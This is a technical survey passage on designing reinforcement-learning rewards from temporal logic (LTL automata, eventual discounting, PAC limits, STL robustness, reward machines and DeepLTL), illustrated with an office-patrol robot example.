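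Büchi automata with unrestricted guessing do not work here, because the right guess may depend on random events that have not happened yet. With a suitable LDBA, some policy in the product achieves the highest satisfaction probability possible in the environment. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) warns that not every translation from LTL produces a suitable LDBA. LDBAs can also be much smaller than Rabin automata. For formulas with no "until" inside an "always", an LDBA's size is at most exponential in the length of the formula, while a Rabin automaton's can be doubly exponential. Hasanbeig and colleagues found that the smaller automata made learning faster.

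The two groups developed their methods at about the same time. An earlier version of the same paper, by Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), describes the work of Hahn's group as a continuation of their own. Both methods follow the same basic procedure:

1. Translate the formula into an LDBA.
2. Start the automaton with the robot, and update its state with each new label. The policy receives both the robot's state and the automaton's state, and can choose any available jump.
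3. Give a reward for each visit to an accepting state, and nothing otherwise.
4. Train the policy with a standard algorithm such as Q-learning.

The LDBA removes the need for Rabin pairs, but the agent can still learn the wrong policy if the designer discounts the rewards in the usual way.

### Discounting visits instead of time

Hahn and colleagues compare policy A, which reaches an accepting state every ten steps, with policy B, which does so at every step but fails half the time. We assume that B's failures happen at the start. A is better because it always satisfies the formula.

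With ordinary discounting and γ = 0.9, a reward at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ. A collects rewards at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on, for a return of 0.9¹⁰/(1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 0.54. When B succeeds, it collects 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so its expected return is 4.5 and the agent chooses B. Raising γ does not change this choice, because B's expected return is at least five times A's for every γ below 1.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, apply the discount only when the run visits an accepting state. The first visit is worth 1, the second γ and the third γ², however many steps pass in between. Any run that satisfies the formula then earns 1/(1 − γ):

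| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Return with ordinary discounting | Return with only visits discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow but certain | 1 | 0.54 | 10 |
| B: fast but risky | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

This idea, which Voloshin and colleagues call eventual discounting, closely resembles earlier methods. In the 2018 method of Hahn and colleagues, each accepting step ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent receives its reward only when that happens. A run with k accepting steps therefore earns the reward with probability 1 − ζᵏ. If ζ = γ, this probability equals (1 − γ) times the return under eventual discounting. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also bases its discounting on the formula, with separate factors for accepting and other states.

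Eventual discounting doesn't reward speed, so a lap every 10,000 steps earns the robot as much as a lap every six. It can also prevent Q-learning from correcting mistaken values. If the table begins with a value of 5 for waiting in "violated", each update replaces this with a reward of 0 plus an undiscounted 5, so the value never falls. Starting every entry at 0 avoids the problem in a table, but a neural network may still produce such errors.

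### How large the error can be

A run that fails should earn nothing, but it earns something if it visits an accepting state a few times first. Voloshin and colleagues used this to bound how far the policy with the highest return can fall short of the best possible satisfaction probability:

shortfall ≤ 2 ln(1/γ) × O

O is the average number of accepting visits in a policy's failed runs, maximized over all policies. If failed patrols never average more than three laps, γ = 0.99 guarantees a shortfall of at most about 0.06. If they can average 50 laps, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

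A large O can lead the agent to choose a very bad policy. Suppose a careless policy has a 0.1% chance of slipping onto the wet floor on each lap. It will eventually slip, so its satisfaction probability is 0, but it completes 999 laps on average first. A cautious policy fails 10% of the time before its first lap and otherwise never fails. With γ = 0.99 and returns scaled so that a perfect policy scores 1, the careless policy scores 0.91 and the cautious one 0.90, so the agent prefers the policy that is certain to fail. At γ = 0.999, the careless policy's score falls to 0.50, and the agent correctly prefers the cautious one.

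Hahn and colleagues proved that, in a finite environment, there is a threshold above which every optimal policy for the reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. But the threshold depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies and on how many accepting steps a run can make before it settles into its long-term behaviour. A designer who does not know the transition probabilities cannot calculate either quantity. In continuous environments there may be no threshold, because the number of those accepting steps can be infinite. Voloshin and colleagues point out that some bad policies then look optimal practically forever.

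The 2018 experiments included a test of this problem. The agent chose between two chains of states. The first had many accepting steps but ended in failure, while the second had none until its end, where the agent could collect them forever. With a low ζ, Q-learning rated the two chains equally and chose between them at random. With a high enough ζ, it always chose the second, although its estimate for the first did not reach the true value of 0 until ζ = 0.9999. A model checker confirmed that the method found the highest satisfaction probability in all 21 test problems, but the largest had only 122 states.

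A high ζ also delays the reward. At ζ = 0.99 the robot completes 100 laps on average before it receives a reward, and at 0.9999 it completes 10,000. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) identified these long episodes as the main drawback of their earlier method. They replaced it with a shaped reward equivalent to discounting accepting steps differently from other steps.

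### Why no fixed amount of experience is enough

Even if the agent knew the right discount factor, it would have too little information in some environments. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) illustrates this with two actions. At each step, one has a small probability p of taking the agent to its goal, and the other has the same probability of taking it to a trap from which it can never reach the goal. Otherwise, nothing happens. The agent does not know which action is which.

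An agent that keeps choosing the first action reaches the goal with probability 1, and one that keeps choosing the second never does. If p is one in a million, an agent that makes 100,000 tries has a 90% chance of seeing nothing happen (0.999999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). It then has to guess. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

tries. For 90% confidence, this comes to about 1.6 million. If p were one in a billion, it would be 1.6 billion. Whatever number of tries the designer settles on, some value of p makes it too small.

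Yang and colleagues proved that the same problem affects every LTL formula that cannot always be decided within some fixed number of steps. For these formulas, no algorithm can give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that holds after a number of steps the designer can calculate in advance for any environment with a given number of states and actions. "Deliver the coffee within 50 steps" is learnable in this sense because 50 steps always decide it, but F c, G ¬w and the patrol formula are not learnable because they have no such bound. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved the same result for reaching and avoiding.

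The result therefore covers tasks that end as well as patrols. It does not contradict the convergence theorem for reward machines, which concerns discounted reward and gives no bound on how long learning takes. Discounting also changes the objective. At γ = 0.99, the good action in the example is worth only about 0.0001, so an agent that guesses wrong loses almost no discounted reward. Alur and colleagues proved that, even for F c, no single reward machine with ordinary discounting gives the right optimal policy for all possible transition probabilities.

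In experiments on the two-action problem, Yang and colleagues varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and tested several existing algorithms, including the one by Hahn's group. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not imply that agents usually fail to learn LTL tasks. For reaching a goal, the worst case may be of little practical interest, since few designers would want a robot that needs a million steps to fetch coffee. Rare events matter more for safety, because at ten steps per second, a one-in-a-million chance of entering the wet floor at each step leads to an accident about every 28 hours.

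### Ways around the limit

The designer can make the formula learnable by adding a deadline. Deadlines are cumbersome in plain LTL, where "stay dry for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms, but other specification languages can express them briefly.

She can also use knowledge of the environment. Brázdil and colleagues gave a PAC guarantee in 2014 for cases where the smallest non-zero transition probability is known. If every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 1%, the chance of missing a given one in 1,000 tries is about 0.00004, so an outcome that has not occurred by then is almost certainly impossible. The guarantee in Fu and Topcu's 2014 paper requires knowing how long the system takes to reach a steady state. A designer could plausibly know either of these things about a simulator she wrote herself, but they are hard to find out for a real building.

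#### Discounted logic

Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, put the discount into the logic itself. Each temporal operator has a factor λ below 1, and a formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each trace. F c is worth λⁿ if the robot first reaches the coffee machine at step n. G ¬w is worth 1 − λⁿ if the robot first enters the wet floor at step n, and 1 if it never does. Events in the distant future barely affect these values, which makes PAC learning possible:

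| Specification | Memory needed for an optimal policy | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine with discounted rewards | Finite | Possible |
| LTL | Finite | Impossible |
| Discounted LTL, same λ throughout | Finite | Possible |
| Discounted LTL, different values of λ | Can be infinite | Possible |

When every operator has the same λ, a reward machine can express the formula exactly. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the positive result to a broad class of objectives, roughly those whose value can be determined to any desired accuracy from a long enough finite run.

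Under the new meaning, F o ∧ G ¬w is worth the smaller of λⁿ and 1 − λᵐ, where n is the step at which the robot reaches the office and m the step at which it enters the wet floor. If the only way to the office crosses the wet floor, every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0 under ordinary LTL. Under the new meaning with λ = 0.99, the best policy is to wait for about 69 steps and then cross, which scores about 0.5. That may be a sensible compromise for some tasks, but the formula now rewards the robot for delaying its entry to the wet floor instead of requiring it never to enter. A robot that has an accident every 28 hours scores about 0.9999 on G ¬w.

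#### Average reward

Another approach keeps the original meaning of LTL and replaces the discounted return with the average reward per step over an infinite run. A reward of 1 per lap still does not work, because policy A averages 0.1 and policy B averages 0.5. Alur and colleagues proved in 2021 that no average-reward machine that reads only labels is correct for GF c in every environment. They left open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states and actions could work.

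Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that it can. Their reward machine gives a reward of 1 at every step once the robot has entered a set of states where it can satisfy the formula forever, whether or not that step is accepting. A's average reward is then 1 and B's is 0.5, matching their probabilities of satisfying the formula.

The robot could exploit this by entering such a set and then standing still. To prevent this, the machine fixes one action for each state in the set so that a robot following these actions keeps visiting accepting states. The rewards stop if the robot deviates. Because the transition probabilities are unknown, the machine records every transition the robot makes and revises its list of good sets when a new transition occurs.

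The record makes the machine exponentially large. For the patrol on the office grid, the product has up to 432 states with four actions each, so even if every action has only one outcome, there are up to 2¹⁷²⁸ possible records. If the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, the record is unnecessary and the machine is about the size of the automaton.

To learn the average-reward policy, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems with γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, …, each more accurately than the last. With probability 1, there is a round after which every policy is optimal. This was the first proof that an agent can learn optimal policies for all LTL formulas in the limit without prior knowledge of the transition probabilities, though only for finite environments that the agent fully observes. The proof is consistent with the impossibility theorem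 because nobody can tell when that round has arrived. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also uses average rewards for never-ending tasks.

### Finding the first reward

All these methods depend on the agent sometimes reaching an accepting state. In the patrol, the robot earns nothing until it has visited both places in the right order, which an untrained robot may rarely do by chance.

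Voloshin and colleagues extend CRM, the replay method for reward machines, to LDBAs. Their algorithm replays each step from every automaton state and also adds every possible jump to the training data.

Replaying single steps works for Q-learning, but PPO needs whole trajectories, so the algorithm reruns each recorded trajectory from different automaton states and inserts jumps at different points. In continuous environments, the PPO policy jumps with a learned probability and otherwise chooses a movement as usual.

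Voloshin and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds, a continuous world with coloured zones and a driving simulator. Replay clearly sped up learning in all of them except the driving simulator. The trained agents appeared to do what the formulas required, but the researchers could not measure the probability of satisfying the formulas in the continuous environments.

The reward remains sparse even with replay. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) adds rewards for partial progress. Its method, CyclER, lists the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state and the cycles that return to one. In the patrol, the robot would receive one reward for reaching the coffee machine and another for reaching the office. Stepping on and off the coffee machine would earn nothing extra, because the automaton stays in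 "needs office".

Some automata contain several cycles, and the environment may make some of them impossible. In one example from Shah and colleagues, the agent has to keep visiting red, yellow and green zones. The automaton has a shortcut for an agent that is in the yellow and green zones at once, but the zones do not overlap. CyclER therefore bases the reward on the cycle along which the agent made the most progress. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the resulting policy satisfies the formula with close to the highest possible probability. In three continuous environments, CyclER did better than earlier shaping methods at finding policies that satisfied the formula and also earned a high ordinary reward.

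The automaton can also guide exploration. An agent can estimate from experience how likely it is to make each of the automaton's transitions, use these estimates to work out which automaton states are closest to acceptance, and receive a bonus for reaching them. This steers it away from paths through the automaton that it can't follow in its environment.

Methods from 2025 use differentiable simulators, which can calculate how a small change in an action would change the outcome. The designer replaces each yes-or-no label with a smooth value that rises as the robot approaches the labelled place. The learning algorithm can then calculate which way to adjust the policy before the robot has completed a single lap. The simulator's physics and labels must both be smooth enough to differentiate, so this would not work on the office grid as it stands.

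### When the formula constrains another reward

A designer may want the robot to patrol and also to save energy. The formula then defines which behaviour is acceptable, and an ordinary reward ranks the acceptable policies. Shah and colleagues state the problem as finding the policy with the highest ordinary return R among those with the highest satisfaction probability. Since the agent cannot observe that probability directly, they use the return V from eventual discounting in its place and maximise

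R + λV

Here λ is a Lagrangian weight, which sets how much the formula counts relative to the ordinary reward, and has nothing to do with the λ of discounted LTL. If λ is too small, the robot may save the most energy by not patrolling at all. Shah and colleagues proved that the formula takes priority if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards for one step, γ is the discount factor for those rewards, and ε is a gap in V between the best policies and all others. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. A policy that ignores the formula could then gain at most 100 in ordinary return. If it loses at least 0.1 in V, a weight above 1,000 makes the exchange unprofitable.

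In practice the designer rarely knows ε, so she has to tune λ, for example by raising it until the robot patrols reliably. The gap may not even exist. If the robot can always lower its risk a little by moving more slowly, no policy is best at satisfying the formula, and a large λ will keep favoring slower movement even though this reduces the ordinary reward.

Even a suitable λ is not enough if the agent never discovers how to satisfy the formula. Shah and colleagues added small purple regions to the world of coloured zones and gave the agent a reward of 1 for each visit to one. Without CyclER, the agent learned to collect these easy rewards and ignored the zones it was supposed to patrol. With CyclER, it received some reward for each zone early in training and learned to patrol them. Once λ was large enough for the agent to learn the patrol, raising it further reduced the ordinary reward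 comparatively little.

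## Rewards for continuous signals: signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL), introduced by Maler and Nickovic in 2004, expresses requirements with thresholds and time bounds. It measures how close a failed run came to passing, whereas a Büchi automaton only distinguishes runs that pass from runs that fail. In STL, G[0,5] φ requires φ to hold at every step from 0 to 5, and F[0,5] φ requires it to hold at one or more of those steps.

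### The robustness score

The robustness ρ(φ, t) of a formula φ at time t is built up from the formula's parts:

- For a proposition μ(s) ≥ c, it is the margin μ(sₜ) − c.
- For ¬φ, it is −ρ(φ, t).
- For φ ∧ ψ, it is the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t). For "or", it is the larger.
- For G[a,b] φ, it is the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b.
- For F[a,b] φ, it is the maximum over the same period.

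Suppose a robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from the walls and come within 1 m of its goal in five steps:

G[0,5](wall ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,5](goal ≤ 1)

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest wall (m) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Wall margin | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Distance to goal (m) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Goal margin | −3 | −2 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

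"Always" takes the lowest wall margin, 0.2, and "eventually" takes the highest goal margin, 0.6. "And" takes the smaller of these, so the run scores 0.2. The run would still pass if every distance in the table changed by less than 0.2 m.

The score is also higher in the middle of a permitted region than at its edge. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) gives an example in which a state must lie between 5 and 10. Two states in the example trajectory meet this requirement, and the one nearer the centre scores 2 while the other scores 1.

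### Two difficulties with using it as a reward

Robustness depends on history. Suppose two robots are at the same spot at step 4, but one passed a wall at a distance of 0.4 m on the way. That robot can no longer score above −0.1, whatever it does next, while the other can still succeed. The time left also matters, because a robot with one step to go must head straight for the goal, while one with more time can take a detour. A small automaton cannot store this information, since the worst margin so far is a real number and the deadlines need clocks. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) notes that this dependence on history limits the use of robustness rewards in long tasks, in random environments and with methods that learn value functions.

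The other difficulty is that a minimum depends only on the worst moment. In the example, the score depends only on the wall distance at step 2. If the robot had finished 0.3 m from the goal instead of 0.4 m, it would still have scored 0.2. Small changes to the other eleven distances do not affect the score.

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, consider this an advantage because the agent always works on whatever is holding it back most. But they also point out that it makes the score sensitive to units. In their experiment with a robot arm, the gripper's position ran from 0 to 100. Without rescaling, a gripper 30 units out of place would score −30, while an arm 0.3 m from its target would score −0.3. The agent would then get no feedback about the arm until the gripper was almost in position, so they rescaled the scores by hand.

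### Adding recent states to the observation

Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, included the agent's recent history in the state. Their formulas have the form G[0,T] φ or F[0,T] φ, where a short window of the run is enough to evaluate φ. In one test, a robot on a grid of 16 cells had to visit two regions within every window of two time steps. The state therefore had to include the robot's last three positions, which increased the number of states from 16 to 676. Each additional position can multiply that number by up to nine, because the robot has nine available moves.

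Q-learning adds up rewards, whereas robustness takes a maximum or minimum over time. To bridge the gap, Aksaray and colleagues used the approximation

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ)),

which is too high by at most (log n)/β. They then dropped the logarithm, so that for an "eventually" formula the agent receives e^(βρ) at each step, where ρ is the robustness of φ over the latest window. A second version replaces ρ with 1 if φ holds and 0 if it does not, to maximise the probability of success.

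They state that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most about (log n)/β, which is 0.04 for eight steps and β = 50. However, the proof assumes that the policy with the highest expected sum also has the highest expected logarithm of that sum, which can be false when outcomes are random. Suppose one route always reaches the goal, but only on the last of eight steps. Another has a 50% chance of being at the goal for all eight steps and otherwise never reaches it. In the pass-or-fail version, the second route earns about four times as much reward on average, so the agent chooses it even though it succeeds half as often.

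In the two-region test, after 2,000 training episodes each, the agent trained on robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of runs, compared with 73.2% for the agent trained on pass or fail. Aksaray and colleagues explain that robustness gives partial credit for near misses, while the pass-or-fail agent searches more or less at random until it succeeds.

### Scoring whole episodes

Li and colleagues avoided step-by-step rewards. Their algorithm samples a batch of trajectories, gives each a weight that grows exponentially with its robustness, and refits the policy to the weighted batch. It compares only complete trajectories, so the robustness score can depend on history.

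Li and colleagues used this method to teach a Baxter robot to put bread in a toaster. The formula required the arm to avoid the table and the toaster's body, reach the slot, keep the gripper closed until then and open it afterwards. Training took 800 episodes of about six seconds each, about 80 minutes of movement in total. The robot then succeeded in all ten trials, while a policy trained on a hand-written reward never learned when to open the gripper. In simulation, the robustness reward did much better than hand-written rewards when an arm had to visit three goals in order, and about as well as a carefully tuned one when there was a single goal. The researchers measured success in simulation by robustness itself, which favours the agents trained on it.

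A single score at the end does not show which of several hundred actions helped. This becomes a serious problem in longer tasks with several stages.

### Smoothed minima and gradients through the formula

A smoothed minimum spreads the feedback over more of the run. One version is

−(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ)).

With β = 10, the six wall margins give 0.15 instead of 0.2. About 63% of the sensitivity now falls on step 2, 23% on step 3 and 9% on step 1. A larger β brings the result closer to the true minimum but concentrates the feedback again. The usual compromise is to start with a small β and raise it during training (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025, *STLCG++*).

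Smoothing can change whether a run passes. The formula above never exceeds the true minimum, so a run that breaks an "always" requirement cannot pass. The matching formula for "eventually" never falls below the true maximum, so a failed run can pass. With β = 10, a robot that spends two steps 1.02 m from its goal gets a score of about 0.05, although it never came within 1 m. Softmin, another common choice, is an average that gives more weight to low values. If the robot in the example had passed the wall at 0.49 m, its true wall score would be −0.01, but softmin would give 0.01. Some newer approximations avoid such errors.

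Once the score is smooth, software can calculate how each state in the run affects it. The program stlcg, from *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), turns any STL formula into a computation graph, which deep-learning libraries use to calculate gradients. It processes a run one step at a time. Kapoor and colleagues processed all the steps at once, which cut computing time on a graphics processor by about 85% to 95%, depending on the library. Their program can also adjust the formula's time bounds by gradient descent.

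Using gradients does not guarantee that a trajectory will satisfy the formula. When Kapoor and colleagues used them to steer a generative model of robot trajectories, 52% of the trajectories satisfied one formula and 63% satisfied another. Training a policy this way also requires a differentiable simulator. In tests reported in *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025), a gradient-based method did well on a robot arm and much worse on a quadrotor. It failed completely on a simulated four-legged robot, probably because the simulator's gradients were inaccurate.

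### Timed subgoals and tubes

Meng and colleagues replace most of the robustness reward with simpler feedback. A task such as "reach A and B within 160 steps" does not specify when to reach each goal. Their method picks times, say step 35 for A and step 120 for B, and rewards the robot for approaching whichever goal is next. It chooses the times partly at random and partly using the robot's value estimates, which become low for impossible schedules during training. The policy receives the current time and the robot's progress through the subgoals as inputs.

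They tested versions of the reward on ten formulas for a point moving in a plane:

| Reward during training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness at the end only | 11.7% |
| Plus a penalty for entering forbidden regions | 46.9% |
| Plus distance to the current subgoal | 84.6% |
| Plus bonuses for each subgoal and for finishing | 89.0% |

The third version fell back to 11.4% when the agent could not observe the time or its progress, so it needed both this memory and the frequent feedback. The full method succeeded 86% of the time on the quadrotor and 62% on the four-legged robot, where most other methods stayed below 10%. The method does not handle formulas with "or" or "always eventually", and Meng and colleagues offer no guarantee that it finds the best policy.

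*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) turns the formula into a tube, a region of space that moves and changes shape over time. Any run that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. In the example with the walls and the goal, the tube would stay half a metre from every wall and end inside the one-metre circle. At each step, the agent receives a reward based on its distance inside the boundary or a penalty based on its distance outside, so the only extra information it needs is the time.

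The method depends on having a tube that the robot can physically follow, and it penalises other routes that would satisfy the formula. The proof requires the robot to be inside the tube at every step, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. With box-shaped tubes, a robot can be outside the box in one direction and still earn a positive reward by being well inside it in another.

### STL formulas inside a reward machine

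Two groups combined STL with reward machines in 2026. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) let the designer write the machine by hand and use STL formulas as the events that trigger its transitions.

The machine has to react before the run is over, so their software calculates an interval that must contain the final score. After step 3 of the wall example, the lowest wall margin so far is 0.2, so the final score cannot be above 0.2. It cannot be below −0.5, because distances are never negative. A transition can fire when the lower end of the interval rises above a threshold or the upper end falls below a threshold.

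One experiment used a cart balancing a pole. The cart had to move to a region on the left and then to one on the right, and stay there. The machine paid 1 per step at first, 2 after the first region and 10 in the second. Some agents stopped on the left and lived off the reward of 2. The designers therefore ended the episode whenever this formula became true:

F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0)

The formula describes a cart that stays on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000 with the formula, while some stayed near 800 without it. The formula removed a loophole that the hand-chosen rewards had created.

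In another experiment, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door on a 12 × 12 grid. Agents with the machine scored 0.98 on average, while agents using ordinary PPO scored 0.20, which corresponds to one success in five training runs. We learn little about STL from this result, because the only events were "has the key" and "has opened the door", which an ordinary reward machine could handle. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues made better use of time bounds in a driving simulator, with events such as following another car too closely for ten steps.

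### Building the machine from the formula

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) generates the whole reward machine automatically. Under the rule "after every visit to the coffee machine, reach the office within 30 seconds", each visit starts a timer, and the robot needs to remember only the timers that are still running. The method translates the formula into an alternating timed automaton to keep track of them. When the formula requires two things at once, the automaton splits into copies, all of which must succeed. In this example, one copy checks for further visits while another runs the timer. When the formula allows a choice, the agent chooses through an extra action, like the jumps in an LDBA.

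The copies share a total weight of 1, and the reward at each step is a small constant r times the weight in accepting states. To encourage wider margins, the machine treats each measurement as slightly uncertain. In one example with r = 0.1, the robot must stay between positions 3 and 5 and, if it leaves, return within one time unit:

| Position | Time since last reading | Chance of being inside | Reward |
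|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | 100% | 0.09 |

At 3.1, the machine assigns a weight of 0.4 to having left. Half of that starts a timer, and the rest stays with the main copy, which now has 0.8. At 5.0, half the timer's weight counts as having returned, and a second timer starts with 0.2. By the third reading, the first timer has run for 1.2 units, so its remaining 0.1 fails permanently, while the second timer succeeds.

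Bozkurt and colleagues proved that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But a robot that starts outside the office cannot get a return of exactly 1 on F o, because it receives nothing until it arrives and the discount reduces all later rewards. A return of 0.9 also does not imply a 90% chance of success, because a run that misses a deadline loses only that timer's share of the weight.

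They tested the method on a cart-pole and four simulated robot arms and hands. A position x had to go above 3 and later below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required x to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit to either side. The comparison agents received robustness as a reward at every step, and either took the last 5, 50 or 500 readings as input or used a recurrent network.

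On the easier task, the new method soon satisfied the formula in every run, and the comparison agents matched it in only one of the five environments. On the harder task, its satisfaction rate was still at or near 100%, while the other agents did much worse. The new method differed from the comparison agents in both rewards and memory, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. A version without the artificial uncertainty satisfied the formulas about as often but usually with smaller margins, which suggests that the automaton mattered most.

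Memory is the main limit. In these tests the list had room for 50 entries. When the list is full, the machine discards any new timer, which permanently lowers the reward. A formula that starts many overlapping timers could therefore fill the list and lose reward.

### Comparison with LTL rewards

| Reward | Feedback | Timing | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to accepting states of an LTL automaton | None until the first visit, unless the designer adds shaping | Order of events; a deadline needs extra states to count steps | Highest satisfaction probability in a finite environment, if the discount factor is close enough to 1 |
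| STL robustness of an episode | One graded score at the end | Deadlines written directly into the formula | A positive exact score proves that this run passed |
| Machine built from an STL formula | Possible at every step | Timers for the deadlines | Satisfaction with probability 1 if the expected return is exactly 1 |

STL formulas with finite time bounds have deadlines, so the theorem that rules out PAC learning for most LTL formulas does not apply to them. But the robustness guarantee applies to a single run, and a designer usually wants to know how often the policy will succeed.

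### How a high average can hide violations

Suppose a cautious policy always keeps 0.6 m from the walls and finishes close to its goal, so every run scores 0.1. A bolder policy keeps 0.9 m away in 80% of runs, scoring 0.4, and hits a wall in the other 20%, scoring −0.5. Its average score is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.22. An agent that maximises average robustness will therefore choose the bolder policy, even though the cautious one never crashes.

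For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues avoid using average robustness as an objective and report it only alongside the satisfaction rate. In their evaluation, they replace negative scores with zero before averaging, which would raise the bolder policy's average to 0.32.

This is consistent with the two-region test, where training on robustness led to more successful runs. Partial credit helps an agent that has not yet found a way to succeed. Once it can succeed, though, extra margin in good runs can offset failures in others. A designer can limit this by capping the score. With a cap of 0.1, the cautious policy still averages 0.1, while the bolder one's average drops to −0.02.

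## Training one policy for many formulas

A policy trained for F(c ∧ F o) handles only that task. If the designer later wants the robot to fetch the mail as well, the new formula has a new automaton, and training starts again. Multi-task methods train an agent once and then apply it to formulas that were not used in training, with no further learning, which researchers call zero-shot generalisation. The policy π(a | s, φ) takes the formula φ as an extra input, and training tries to maximise the satisfaction probability averaged over a distribution of formulas. A policy with a high average can still fail badly on a particular formula.

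Formulas vary in length and structure, but a neural network needs numbers in a fixed format. The methods differ mainly in what they give the policy in place of the formula.

### What the policy receives

In *LTL2Action* (2021), Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues gave the policy the part of the formula that remained to be satisfied. A procedure called LTL progression rewrites the formula after every step. When the robot reads {c}, F(c ∧ F o) becomes F o, and when it then reads {o}, the formula becomes "true". If it reads {w}, G ¬w becomes "false". A graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph, turns the formula's syntax tree into numbers for the policy. Agents that received the whole remaining formula found better solutions than short-sighted ones, and they could follow much larger formulas than those in training. But progression cannot track a patrol such as GF c ∧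 GF o, because that formula stays the same whatever the robot reads and so never becomes "true".

RAD-embeddings, a 2024 method by Yalcinkaya and colleagues, encodes the automaton instead. A graph network first learns to summarise many deterministic finite automata, and the policy then learns to act on these summaries. Jackermeier and Abate point out that these automata cannot express endless tasks either.

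GCRL-LTL, which Qiu, Mao and Zhu published in 2023, trains a policy to reach one proposition at a time. Given a new formula, the method searches the Büchi automaton for a good route, using learned values to weight the transitions. The policy then reaches the propositions along that route in order. This works for tasks that never end. However, GCRL-LTL accounts for what to avoid only when carrying out the route, not when choosing it.

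Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL also searches the automaton, but its policy sees the whole path ahead.

### DeepLTL step by step

Suppose the robot has to visit the coffee machine and the mail room, in either order, and keep off the wet floor. With m for "at the mail room", the formula is

F c ∧ F m ∧ G ¬w

Its automaton has the states "start", "coffee only", "mail only", "both" and "violated", and "both" is accepting. DeepLTL handles the formula in four steps:

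1. It lists every path from the current automaton state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. Here the cycle is just "both" looping back to itself, and there are two paths to it, one through "coffee only" and one through "mail only".
2. It turns each path into a sequence of pairs. The first part of a pair contains the labels that move the automaton along the path, and the second contains the labels that move it anywhere else.
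3. It estimates the value of each sequence from the robot's present position and picks the highest.
4. The policy follows that sequence until the automaton changes state, and the procedure then repeats.

The two sequences begin as follows, and both continue with a pair that only requires the robot to stay off the wet floor:

| Path | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee first | Reach {c}, avoid {m} and {w} | Reach {m}, avoid {w} |
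| Mail first | Reach {m}, avoid {c} and {w} | Reach {c}, avoid {w} |

Suppose the robot needs 9 steps if it gets coffee first and 13 if it gets the mail first. With γ = 0.94 and a reward of 1 for finishing, the two sequences have values of about 0.57 and 0.45, so the robot goes for coffee. If the coffee route ends with a 20% chance of slipping onto the wet floor, which gives a reward of −1 instead of 1, its value drops to about 0.34 and the robot gets the mail first. DeepLTL can therefore use the value estimates to account for danger when it plans.

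The first pair in each row is stricter than necessary, since passing through the mail room on the way to the coffee machine does no harm. DeepLTL therefore forbids a label only if it would lower the estimated value by more than a set threshold. Raising the threshold lets the robot deviate more from its chosen path.

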